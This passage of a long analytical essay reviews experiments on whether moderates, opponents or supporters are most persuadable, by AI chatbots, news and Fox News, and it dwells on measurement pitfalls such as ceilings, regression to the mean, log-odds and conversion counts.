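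Even a gap that large doesn't show how much moderates moved. Suppose that 40% of participants disagreed, 20% were in the middle and 40% agreed. If participants moved by 16 points on average and those who disagreed moved by 26, the other 60% moved by about 9 points on average. Everyone in that 60% could have moved by about 9 points, or the people in the middle could have moved by 28 and those who agreed not at all, in which case moderates would have moved most.

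*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study led by Kobi Hackenburg, compared AI with human persuaders ranging from members of the public to champion debaters. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, then discussed it by text. Among those who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

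Those figures show that AI converted more opponents than people did, but the 48% overstates AI's effect. Some opponents would have changed sides after a chat about something else, because they started near the midpoint or answered carelessly the first time. If 10% of opponents in a control group also changed sides, for example, AI's effect on conversions would be 38 percentage points.

The study also found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and 3.7 points among people at the 75th. These figures measure only how much better AI did than humans, so they don't show that AI moved less favourable people more than twice as far as more favourable people.

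If human persuaders moved the less favourable people by 8 points and the more favourable people by 7, AI would have moved them by 16.7 and 10.7 points. But if humans moved the first group by 3 points and the second by 11, AI would have moved them by 11.7 and 14.7, so the more favourable people would have moved further. The researchers also point out that people who already agreed had less room to change.

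Most of the change in opinion did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg's team surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 points. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After drops that large, most of the conversions are unlikely to have lasted, though repeated conversations might have preserved more of them.

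### Getting supporters to act

The clearest evidence on mobilisation comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, another study led by Hackenburg, with 14,779 British adults. Participants rated their support for a real petition from 1 to 7. The petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs on farms. Some participants then talked with an AI that tried to get them to sign, while a control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. Signing took some effort, because participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the campaign.

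In the first of two experiments, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. People also donated 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus payment to the group behind the petition. In the second experiment, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points. These are big effects for conversations of about seven minutes, but the researchers paid participants to take part, and most people would not give a campaign chatbot that much attention.

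The team split participants by prior support for the petition and found that opinions changed mainly among non-supporters, while behaviour changed mainly among supporters. They checked whether participants running out of room on the scale could explain this and concluded that it could not.

This pattern gives the third position its name, but it is weaker evidence about opponents than it might seem. In the first experiment, a supporter was anyone who answered 6 or 7, so the non-supporters included firm opponents at 1, neutral people at 4 and mild supporters at 5. If most of the change in opinion came from people at 4 and 5, the result would support the claim that moderates are the most persuadable. In the second experiment, the researchers used the whole scale, but they tested only whether effects rose or fell steadily along it, which can't reveal a peak in the middle. The analysis was also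 exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

Supporters may also act more often because they start closer to signing. Suppose that each person has a hidden willingness to sign from 0 to 100 and signs if it is above 70. A conversation raises everyone's willingness by 10 points. A supporter who starts at 65 reaches 75 and signs, while an opponent who starts at 20 reaches 30 and doesn't. The conversation changes only supporters' behaviour, even though it raises everyone's willingness equally, as Coppock would expect.

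Other results from the study suggest that signing depends on more than how far a conversation moves people's opinions. If it depended only on that, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most should also have gained the most signatures, but they did not. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither can be distinguished from zero.

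The results for individual strategies show the difference. Telling the AI to give people facts and expert findings about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. Letting the AI choose among all the techniques raised it the most, by 23.7 points. So a person who already thinks child poverty is a scandal may not need another statistic about it, but may well respond to a suggestion to sign the petition now, before going back to work.

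Still, the facts-only version produced about two-thirds as many extra signatures as the best version. Information may help to mobilise people too, or the conversation may work partly by reminding people and asking them directly to sign, whatever else the AI says.

The study that compared AI with human experts also tested charitable donations. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated. This suggests that mobilisation may depend on asking at the right moment. A petition or a charity can do that, but it is harder when the decision comes weeks later.

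The distinction between opinions and actions matters for vaccines too. In the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues, chatbots raised parents' intentions to vaccinate but did not detectably raise the number of children vaccinated. Parents who are already willing may need help booking an appointment more than they need persuading. A chatbot that gave this help might substantially increase the number of children vaccinated while barely changing average opinion. The petition experiments make this plausible but don't test it, because signing a petition is far easier than taking a child to a clinic.

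### When opponents resist

Not every AI experiment finds that opponents move further. Aldahoul and colleagues (2026) found that people's odds of moving were about half as high when a language model argued against their party as when it sided with their party (odds ratio 0.51). If 50% of people moved when the model sided with their party, this ratio would mean that about 34% moved when it argued against their party. If 20% moved when it sided with their party, about 11% would move when it argued against it.

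This result and that of the election experiments, in which chatbots had their largest effects on supporters of the other candidate, can both be true if opponents resist more but also have further to go. In the Bayesian formula, a person's shift is the distance to the message multiplied by the weight they give it. Suppose the message is at 100, and people close 30% of the distance when the argument comes from their own side and 10% when it comes from the other side. In an election, a supporter might start at 90 and an opponent at 10, so the supporter moves 3 points and the opponent 9. On an unfamiliar policy question, both might start at 50, so the supporter moves 15 points and the opponent 5.

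So opponents could look more persuadable in a presidential race and less persuadable on a question few people had thought about, even if they were equally resistant in both. If this is the explanation, the gap between the parties should shrink or reverse when researchers compare people who start at the same point on the scale. It would also mean that being on the other side politically and disagreeing on the issue have opposite effects, so an experiment that measures only one could easily attribute the other's effect to it.

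Trust in the source is another possible reason for the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, and people who hear arguments against their own party may suspect bias without any warning. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports that researchers in the American election experiment told participants the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Both could be true if people worked out the chatbot's purpose for themselves. But opponents probably give a fairer hearing to a chatbot they regard as neutral than to one with a party's name on it.

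In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person on topics they had classified by whether people tend to hold weak, medium or strong opinions about them. This design can show whether an AI has more of an advantage on some topics than on others. But some participants don't feel strongly about a topic on which most people do, and topics differ in many other ways, such as how much evidence there is to discuss. Comparing topics therefore can't replace comparing people with different prior stances on the same topic.

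Salvi and colleagues also describe a related disagreement about tailored messages. Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same message. In their experiment, GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent. In Poland, however, Lin and colleagues detected no drop in persuasion when a chatbot didn't tailor its arguments. This result fits Coppock's view that the same arguments work on most people, although people could still differ in how far a general argument moves them.

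### Why a chatbot might differ from a news article

The Twitter study found the largest effects among hesitant people, while the chatbot studies found large effects among opponents. Flaws in the Twitter study may explain much of that difference, but the amount of evidence in the messages could also matter. In the comparison with human experts, a chatbot made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to the speed and length of a human debater's writing, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. Across types of persuader, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

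The Bayesian formula predicts that a stronger message should have relatively more effect on opponents. The earlier example used a single article at 90 on the scale, with a variance of 900. If a conversation instead provides nine separate pieces of evidence, each as informative as that article, their combined variance is 900 / 9 = 100.

| Person | Prior position | Prior variance | Shift after one article | Shift after nine pieces of evidence |
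|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 50 | 400 | 12.3 | (400 / 500) × 40 = 32 |
| Firm opponent | 10 | 100 | 8.0 | (100 / 200) × 80 = 40 |

The opponent's opinion shifts less than the moderate's after the article but more after the conversation. Once the evidence is strong enough, it outweighs the opponent's greater certainty, and how far her opinion has to shift matters more.

Real conversations are unlikely to match this calculation closely. The claims in a conversation overlap, and an opponent may decide after the third one that the chatbot is biased and discount the rest. The shifts of 32 and 40 points are also much larger than the effects in most of the experiments. Researchers could test the calculation by giving the same people either a short message or a long conversation about the same vaccine. As the amount of evidence grows, opponents' opinions should start to shift as much as moderates'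 do, and perhaps more.

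## Does the measurement create the pattern?

Researchers may disagree about whose views change most partly because they measure change differently. They can record points on a scale, the share of people whose stance changed, or the number who switched sides. Each measure can make a different group look the most persuadable, even when a message affects everyone equally. The choice of comparison group can also distort the result. Some of these distortions make moderates look more persuadable than they are, and others do this for opponents.

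### Equal pushes on a probability scale

Many outcomes in persuasion research are probabilities, such as the chance that someone will vote or that a parent will vaccinate a child. A probability can't rise above 100% or fall below 0%, so the same push produces a smaller change near either end.

Statisticians usually handle this with log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 90% means odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 2.2 in this case. They are 0 at a probability of 50% and about −2.2 at 10%, with no upper or lower limit. Adding 0.5 to someone's log-odds multiplies their odds by about 1.65, wherever they start.

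| Starting probability | Log-odds before | Log-odds after a push of 0.5 | New probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | −1.7 | 15% | +5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 62% | +12 points |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.7 | 94% | +4 points |

The same push moved the person in the middle more than twice as far as either of the others. Under Bayes's rule, an argument that is 1.65 times as likely to turn up when a claim is true as when it is false adds 0.5 to the log-odds of everyone who judges it that way. This is why a report barely moved Coppock's climate sceptics but shifted an undecided person much further.

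Conversely, equal changes in percentage points can be unequal changes in log-odds. If three people start at 10%, 50% and 90% and each rise by 8 percentage points, their log-odds rise by 0.68, 0.32 and 1.69, so the person who started at 50% moves least on that scale.

The right scale depends on the question. A health agency that wants to know how many more people will get vaccinated should count percentage points, because each point is one more person in every hundred. A researcher who wants to know whether moderates are more susceptible to an argument has good reason to look at log-odds as well, because a difference in points may reflect only where people started.

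This affects the Twitter study, in which Jiang and colleagues measured the share of users whose stance moved in a given direction. They expected vaccine-hesitant users to change stance more often than committed ones. If 30% of hesitant users and 5% of committed users move toward vaccination after sharing centrist news, a push of 0.5 from left-leaning news would raise those shares to 41% and 8%. The effect would be 11 points among the hesitant and 3 among the committed, although both groups received the same push. Subtracting the changes among people who shared centrist news removes the difference in the groups' baseline rates of change, but not this compression.

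The only effect stated in the paper's text, about 10 points among anti-vaccine users, could even reflect a strong push. If the share of these users who moved rose from 5% to 15%, the log-odds rose by 1.2. The same rise in log-odds would take the share among hesitant users from 30% to 59%, so we could call hesitant users easier to push only if their effect exceeded 29 points. The starting shares of 5% and 30% are invented, and the real ones could be closer together.

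Some scales from 0 to 100 don't measure probabilities. A rating of 70 on a scale from strong support for Harris to strong support for Trump is not a 70% chance of anything. There is therefore no particular reason to expect equal pushes to have smaller effects near the ends, as they do on a probability scale, although ratings still can't go below 0 or above 100.

### Ceilings and floors

A person who already rates a candidate at 100, the top of the scale, can't give a higher rating. Suppose a chatbot would raise everyone's support by 6 points if the scale had no limit. Ten opponents start at 10 and rise to 16. Of ten supporters, four start at 90 and rise to 96, while the other six start at 100 and stay there. The supporters' average rise is 2.4 points, so opponents look two and a half times as persuadable as supporters.

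This problem is serious in the election experiments. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the research team agrees that ceiling effects probably lowered its estimates. One referee suggested that letting people discuss the issue they cared about most may have made the problem worse, since people may hold particularly strong views on it. The team added this possibility to the paper's discussion.

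Two other referees, Vargiu and Nai, suggested leaving out people who already gave their candidate the highest possible rating, but acknowledged that this would not fully remove the problem. It would do so in the example above, because the four remaining supporters all have room to rise by 6 points. If those four had started at 97, however, they could have risen by only 3, and supporters would still look half as persuadable as opponents.

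Leaving out people at the top of the scale also changes who is in the group. American supporters who initially rated their likelihood of voting below 100 showed effects of 4 to 5 points, as the previous section described. Among those who started at 100, Lin and colleagues found differences of only 0.8 points for Trump supporters and 0.5 for Harris supporters. Nobody in these groups could rise, so these differences mean people's ratings fell slightly less after they talked to their own candidate's chatbot. The ceiling must explain some of the gap between people who started at 100 and people who started lower. But people who aren't sure they will vote may also be easier to encourage, and leaving out the people at 100 doesn't separate the two explanations.

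Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, used this check in an experiment with 616 people in Britain. Participants rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far, and most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. When the researchers dropped people with extreme initial opinions, the effects remained significant and similar in size. They also used ordered beta regression, which models answers at the ends of a scale separately from answers in between. These checks are reassuring about the average effect, but they don't show whether people near one end of the scale would have moved as far as people near the other if they had had room. A statistical model can be used to estimate this, but only by assuming that people at the end respond like people close to it.

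Another option is to express each change as a share of the room left on the scale. A supporter who rises from 90 to 92 has used 20% of their room, and an opponent who rises from 10 to 19 has used 10%. The supporter then looks twice as responsive, although the opponent moved more than four times as far. This correction assumes that each further point is harder to gain as people approach the end of the scale, which may not be true.

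The most convincing solution is to argue against people's existing views, because then even people at either end of the scale have its full length to move across. Lin and colleagues did this with the strong supporters and strong opponents in their experiment on psychedelics, and Vargiu and Nai found it convincing. However, this method can't measure how supporters respond to arguments they agree with, which a campaign needs to know if it wants to strengthen its own side.

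A ceiling can also make the middle look most persuadable. This happens when the outcome is the gap between two chatbots that argue for opposite sides, as in the main results of the election experiments. Suppose each chatbot pushes everyone by 5 points in its own direction:

| Starting point | After the chatbot that pushes down | After the chatbot that pushes up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
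| 50 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 5 |

Only people with room to move in both directions can show the full gap, so moderates appear twice as persuadable as everyone else. Ceilings therefore exaggerate opponents' movement in one comparison and moderates' movement in the other. Lin and colleagues tested whether the gap varied with people's first preference, but they assumed that it rose or fell in a straight line across the scale, so their test would miss a peak among moderates.

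### Counting people who cross a line

The number of people a message converts depends heavily on how many were already close to the cutoff for support. In this invented population of 1,000, a message moves everyone by 8 points, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter.

| Prior stance | People | Stance afterwards | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 18 | 0 |
| 30 | 200 | 38 | 0 |
| 45 | 200 | 53 | 200 |
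| 65 | 200 | 73 | 0 |
| 85 | 200 | 93 | 0 |

A researcher could accurately report that the message converted a third of the 600 people who were opposed, or that it converted every mild opponent and no firm ones. The second description could lead them to conclude that only people near the middle are persuadable, even though the message had the same effect on everyone. If the message had instead moved the people at 10 by 35 points, they would have ended at 45, and the number of conversions would not have changed.

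The same difficulty applies to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which found that AI won over 48% of opponents. That conversion rate alone doesn't show how far opponents moved. If their first answers were spread evenly between 0 and 50 and everyone moved by the same amount, converting 48% of them would require a shift of 24 points. If their first answers were spread evenly between 30 and 50, a shift of just under 10 points would be enough.

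Conversions can still be the right thing to count. A referee on the election experiments said that a fall from 100 to 98 is not a very meaningful concession, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The research team agreed that moving people at the extremes probably doesn't change votes, and reported results from a separate question asking how people would vote if the election were held that day. Vote choice is a sensible way to measure a chatbot's effect on an election, but it is a poor guide to who is most open to persuasion.

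The effect can also depend on which choice people face. In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote in the first round, which had several candidates, and in a runoff between the two main ones. Compared with the chatbot for Trzaskowski, the chatbot for Nawrocki raised Nawrocki's vote by 6.3 percentage points in the first round and 13.3 points in the runoff. The participants and conversations were the same for both questions. Perhaps some people warmed to Nawrocki but still preferred a third candidate, so their change of opinion appeared only in the runoff.

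Signing a petition is another yes-or-no outcome, and supporters may be easier to mobilise partly because they start closer to signing. In the first experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations raised support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect, but raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. People who were already close to signing could help explain this difference, since a small increase in support might be enough to get them to sign.

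### Extreme answers that drift inwards

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a woman is about 95% likely to vote, and when asked, she is equally likely to answer 90 or 100. If researchers pick out everyone like her who answered 100, half of them will answer 90 the next time, and the group's average will fall to 95 even though nothing has discouraged them from voting. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any group chosen for its extreme answers.

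Lin and colleagues saw a small fall of this kind in Poland. Among people who started at 100 and talked with a chatbot supporting their own candidate, the average likelihood of voting fell by 0.2 points for Trzaskowski supporters and 0.6 for Nawrocki supporters. These chatbots are unlikely to have put them off voting. The team attributes the falls to regression to the mean, since people who start at 100 can only go down. Neither fall is clearly distinguishable from zero, but both illustrate why simply comparing answers before and after a conversation can mislead.

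If answers are equally spread out both times, we can estimate the drift:

expected second answer = average + r × (first answer − average)

Here r is the correlation between first and second answers without any persuasion. Suppose the average answer is 50, r is 0.9, and a chatbot raises everyone's support by 3 points. An opponent who starts at 10 drifts up by 4 points, so their support appears to rise by 7. A moderate at 50 doesn't drift, so their support rises by 3. A supporter at 90 drifts down by 4, so their support appears to fall by 1. A researcher who looked only at changes over time would conclude that the chatbot works best on opponents and slightly backfires on supporters.

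This matters for the finding that election chatbots moved opponents further than supporters, because that comparison uses changes between the first and second answers. In the American experiment, likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris. First answers and the type of conversation together explained 94% of the variation in second answers, which implies a correlation of about 0.97. The average answer was about 44, so the formula predicts that a Trump supporter who started at 95 would drift by about 1.5 points. The real figure is probably lower, because Trump supporters are likely to drift towards the typical Trump supporter's answer rather than the average of both sides, and because the conversations themselves will have lowered the correlation a little.

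On this rough estimate, drift could explain some but not all of the 3.9 points. It could distort the comparison with supporters more, because it adds to opponents' apparent movement and subtracts from supporters'. If each group drifted by 1.5 points, the difference between them would be 3 points too large.

A control group with the same starting views removes the problem, because its members drift too. The psychedelics experiment had such a group for strong opponents. Lin and colleagues' regression predicts that an opponent who first answered 0 would later answer 6.7 in the control group and 21.6 after talking with a chatbot that argued for legalisation. If we compared only the answers before and after the conversation, we would attribute all 21.6 points to the chatbot, but its effect was 14.8.

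People with different starting opinions drift by different amounts, so researchers need to compare people who started in the same place or adjust for where they started. Comparing supporters in the message group with a control group made up of everyone does neither. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compares the final opinions of randomly assigned groups, adjusting for participants' first answers.

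### When a person's stance decides which argument they hear

In some experiments, the persuader argues against the participant's initial view. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested whether a short warning protects people from a persuasive chatbot. The warning explained that an AI can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two studies, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing policy or one of 15 other political questions with a chatbot. The chatbot tried to raise the ratings of people who started below 40 out of 100 and lower the ratings of people who started above 60. For people between 40 and 60, the direction was random.

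This rule suits the study's purpose because it gives nearly everyone plenty of room to change their views and exposes most people to arguments they don't already agree with. The researchers assigned the warning at random, so the people who saw it and the people who didn't had similar views and heard similar arguments. Both groups also drift by the same amount on average, so drift can't explain the difference between them. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%).

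But the rule can't show how persuasion varies with prior stance, because everyone talked to a persuasive chatbot. Outside the middle band, the chatbot pushed people in the direction they would have drifted anyway. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the chatbot moves everyone 6 points in its chosen direction. People who start at 10 or 90 would appear to move 10 points, because they also drift by 4, while people who start at 50 would appear to move 6. People at the extremes would look much more persuadable than people in the middle, even though the chatbot had the same effect on everyone. Orchinik and Rand themselves say that the overall changes are not clean causal estimates of persuasion, but that the comparisons between people with and without a warning are.

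A control group would solve only part of this problem. People always heard arguments against their own view of denser housing. If opponents moved further than supporters, they might be more open-minded, or the case for building more homes might be stronger. The psychedelics experiment has the same weakness, since strong opponents and strong supporters of legalisation heard only arguments against their own view. Its control groups remove the drift, but they don't make the two sets of arguments equally strong.

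Frantzi and colleagues avoided this by assigning the chatbot's position at random, regardless of people's prior views. They found that the chatbot moved people more when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough than when it argued the opposite. If they had assigned the first position only to critics of feminism and the second only to supporters, critics could have looked more persuadable just because they heard the more persuasive chatbot.

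### One push compared with two

The largest figure in the psychedelics experiment, 22.7 points for people in the middle, is the gap between the effects of two chatbots persuading in opposite directions, while the 14.8 points for strong opponents measure persuasion in only one direction. If the two chatbots had equally large effects on the middle group, each moved it by about 11.4 points, less than strong opponents moved.

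Lin and colleagues also asked about two broader policies. The same correction gives a similar result for both:

| Outcome | Strong opponents, one push | Middle, gap between two pushes | Middle, half the gap | Strong supporters, one push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ballot measure | +14.8 | 22.7 | 11.4 | −5.6 |
| Legalising psychedelics in general | +17.2 | 16.1 | 8.1 | −5.1 |
| Legalising drugs overall | +7.6 | 8.9 | 4.4 | −4.1 |

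In every row, the middle group moves less than strong opponents and more than strong supporters. But the same people answered all the questions, so the three rows are not independent evidence.

There is some support for splitting the gap in half, since opposing arguments were followed by shifts of similar size. The regression for the middle group predicts that someone who started at exactly 50 would end at about 39 after arguments against the ballot measure and 62 after arguments for it, a fall of 11 points and a rise of 12. In the Canadian election experiment, people's preferences moved 4.6 points towards Carney after they talked to the pro-Carney chatbot and 5.2 points towards Poilievre after they talked to the pro-Poilievre one. In Poland, each chatbot moved people by about 5.2 points. These are changes over time without a neutral control group, so they could include some change that would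 have happened anyway.

The feminism experiment shows the risk of relying on this too much. Its two opposing chatbots had unequal effects, so halving the gap between them would have overestimated one effect and underestimated the other. Using the chatbot with no assigned position as a neutral baseline would also have been misleading, because it moved people in the pro-feminist direction.

The middle group would match strong opponents' 14.8-point movement on the ballot measure if the arguments for legalisation accounted for about 65% of the 22.7-point gap, which is quite possible. The estimate for opponents is also imprecise because it comes from only 99 people. If the arguments for legalisation accounted for exactly half the gap, opponents would have moved 3.5 points more than the middle group, but a rough confidence interval for that difference runs from 6 points less to 13 points more.

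Averaging the shifts at the two extremes gives a comparison that doesn't depend on the split. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points after arguments for the measure, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points after arguments against it, an average of 10.2. The middle group averaged 11.4 points across the same two sets of arguments, and chance could easily explain the difference. On this comparison, the experiment fits Coppock's claim of roughly equal movement better than the claim that the middle moves most.

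The same mistake is easy to make when comparing studies. The Canadian experiment's headline effect of 10.0 points is the gap between chatbots arguing opposite sides, while AI's effect of 12.9 points in the comparison with human experts is the gap between a persuasive AI and a neutral chat. Measured against a neutral chat, the Canadian effect is probably about 5 points.

### Which findings hold up

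The finding that strong opponents can change their minds is well supported, because none of the problems described here can explain their 14.8-point shift in the psychedelics experiment. The smaller shift among strong supporters is equally well supported. But the 22.7-point figure is not evidence that people in the middle moved most.

In the elections, opponents probably moved, especially since the gaps between opposing chatbots show that the conversations had a real effect. It is much less certain that they moved further than supporters, because ceilings and drift both exaggerate the difference. Lin and colleagues have made their numerical data public, so other researchers could group people by their starting preference and compare the two chatbots within each group. That would remove the drift and show whether the effect peaks in the middle, but they would still have to allow for the ceilings.

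Orchinik and Rand plan to release their data, which researchers could also use to study people in the middle. The direction of persuasion was random for people who started between 40 and 60, so half the gap between the two directions would be a fair estimate of the average effect on them. There is no equivalent estimate for people who started outside that range.

The estimates of the average effects on petition signing are sound because the researchers compared randomly assigned groups. To find out whether the conversations affected supporters more than non-supporters, we would need to know what share of each signed without any persuasion, and then compare the changes in log-odds as well as in percentage points. To interpret the 48% conversion rate, we would also need to know what share of opponents changed sides after a neutral chat.

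The Twitter result is the hardest to check. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often people in each group changed stance after sharing centrist news. Without those rates, nobody can tell whether slanted news influenced hesitant users more strongly or whether the same influence produced a larger change in them because they were already changing stance more often.

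## Does the pattern depend on who sees the message?

Measurement explains part of the disagreement between the news studies and the AI experiments, and exposure, meaning who sees a message and how much of it they see, may explain another part. People in the Twitter study chose which articles to share, while the AI experiments paid people to have a conversation they might never have started.

For any group, the average change outside an experiment is

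average change = share of the group exposed × effect on those exposed

In this invented example, opponents are the easiest to persuade, but few of them read the article:

| Prior stance | People | Effect on those who read it | Share who read it | Average change in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 300 | +6 points | 10% | +0.6 |
| Middle | 400 | +4 points | 60% | +2.4 |
| Supportive | 300 | +2 points | 30% | +0.6 |

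An experiment in which everyone read the article would correctly find that opponents changed their views most, while a survey taken after the article had spread on its own would correctly find that people in the middle did.

The example also assumes that the people who read the message are typical of their group, which is doubtful. The few opponents who shared left-leaning articles in the Twitter study were probably not typical of opponents either. People's choice of what to read can therefore change the size of the message's effect as well as the number of people who see it.

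Jiang and colleagues compared Twitter users who had all shared something, so unequal reach can't directly explain their result. But the people who read the news might have been unusual in ways that do explain it. To separate the effect of news from the choice to read it, researchers need exposure that people didn't fully choose.

### A channel number as a natural experiment

American cable television provides some exposure of this kind. Pinna, Picard and Goessmann (2022), in *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, studied Fox News, a conservative channel whose hosts raised doubts about Covid vaccines. Counties where people watch a lot of Fox differ from other counties in many ways, so comparing their vaccination rates would not show the channel's effect. The researchers instead used Fox's position in the local channel list, which varies from place to place. People who flick through the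 channels tend to spend more time on those with low numbers.

If Fox's channel numbers are unrelated to local views on vaccines, they work a little like random assignment. Economists call this a natural experiment. Pinna and colleagues used the channel numbers to predict how much Fox each county watched, then tested whether counties with higher predicted viewing had fewer vaccinations.

Suppose Fox is on channel 30 in some counties and channel 60 in others that are otherwise similar. The average household watches it for 4 hours a week in the first set and 3 hours in the second. Each week, 2.0 people in every 100 complete their vaccination in the first set and 2.5 in the second. The estimated effect of an extra hour is

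(2.0 − 2.5) / (4 − 3) = −0.5 vaccinations per 100 people per week

The real data covered about 2,750 counties. In May and June 2021, an extra weekly hour of Fox for the average household, about 30% more than usual, reduced completed vaccinations by 0.35 to 0.76 per 100 people each week.

In the study's statistical model, about 4.2 extra hours of viewing a week (one standard deviation across counties) meant 1.5 to 3.2 fewer vaccinations per 100 people each week. If that had lasted for all eight weeks, it would have added up to 12 to 26 fewer vaccinations per 100 people. That seems implausibly large for one channel, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

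The method also depends on how Fox got its channel numbers. Ananyev, Poyker and Tian (2021), in *The safest time to fly*, used the same approach to show that people travelled more during the first weeks of the pandemic where Fox was easier to find. They warn that channels lobby cable companies for lower numbers. In 2007, Fox publicly celebrated a move from channel 46 to 44 in one market. They therefore used positions from 2005, whereas Pinna and colleagues used positions from 2016. If Fox had lobbied hardest where viewers already distrusted government health advice, the later positions would partly reflect local opinion. Pinna and colleagues found no sign that position was related to earlier characteristics of the counties, and their results held when they adjusted for how each county had voted as far back as 1992. These checks help, but past votes are an imperfect guide to what people thought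 of a new vaccine.

The study found no significant effect for the other two big news channels, CNN and MSNBC. This is weak evidence that they had no effect, because channel position predicted their viewing poorly. The first-stage F-statistic, which measures how strongly position predicts viewing, should be above about 10. It was 13.9 for Fox, 4.5 for MSNBC and 2.5 for CNN.

### Marginal does not mean moderate

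Fox had a detectable effect only on people under 65. About 40% of older people had not yet had the vaccine, so there was still room for an effect in that group. Pinna and colleagues suggest that younger people were easier to discourage because they had less to gain from vaccination. They conclude that Fox persuaded "marginal vaccine recipients" not to get vaccinated.

This finding about "marginal" people does not necessarily support Jiang and colleagues, because "marginal" does not mean vaccine-hesitant. Economists call people marginal when they are so close to the line between two choices that a small push changes what they do. Pinna and colleagues had vaccination totals for whole counties and did not know what any individual thought of vaccines beforehand. Anyone who would have been vaccinated if not for Fox was marginal by definition, whatever their prior stance.

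How close someone is to that line depends on more than their opinion of the vaccine. A 28-year-old warehouse worker may think the vaccine is safe and still put it off because he expects Covid to be mild and would lose a day's pay. He is marginal even though he supports vaccination. A 75-year-old moderate with serious doubts may book an appointment at once because she fears the disease more than the vaccine, so she is not marginal.

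The estimate cannot reflect any effect on committed opponents, because they were never going to be vaccinated. Fox could have made them much more hostile to vaccines without changing the vaccination rate. This floor effect in behaviour would make opponents seem unpersuadable even if their opinions had changed a lot.

The natural experiment also measures Fox's effect only on casual channel surfers, because channel position changes how much they watch. Devoted fans and people who can't stand Fox will behave the same way wherever the channel is. Casual surfers may be easier to persuade than fans, who have already heard most of what Fox has to offer, or harder, because they pay less attention. Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that these viewers may differ from the general population.

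County surveys from March 2021 suggest that Fox changed what people thought as well as what they did. Reported hesitancy was higher where channel position led people to watch more Fox, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. The researchers also found no effect on flu vaccination from 2016 to 2018 and infer that Fox had not made people sceptical of vaccines in general. That inference is shaky because the flu data came from Medicare, whose members are mostly over 65, and Fox had no detectable effect on Covid vaccination in that age group either. The flu estimates also had margins of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

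### A true story that 50 million people saw

Exposure matters even more in a 2024 study of Facebook by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, an article from an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used the results to predict the effects of 13,206 vaccine links that circulated on Facebook between January and March 2021, and weighted each link by its number of views.

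Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more likely than others to make the people who saw them less willing to get vaccinated. But they drew only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, or 0.3%. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines drew hundreds of millions of views, and many came from respectable newspapers. More than 50 million people saw a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. The researchers estimate that unflagged sceptical stories lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per American Facebook user, and flagged ones by 0.05.

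A rough calculation shows where the second figure comes from. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so 8.7 million views is 0.037 views per user. In the surveys, false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions by 1.5 points. Multiplying 0.037 by 1.5 gives 0.056 points, close to the published 0.05. If each view of an unflagged story lowered intentions by 1 point, a drop of 2.28 points would take about 2.3 views per user, or some 530 million in all.

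In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen estimates that roughly 3 million more people might have been willing to get vaccinated and done so if they had not seen this content. That is fewer than the 5.3 million people who make up 2.28% of 233 million, presumably because people don't always do what they intend to.

These totals don't show whether the people who changed were moderates. Neither CIDRAP nor Penn Engineering reports effects by people's earlier intentions, and an average per user could hide large differences. It could also be wrong if the people who see a lot of sceptical content respond differently from the people in the surveys. In general,

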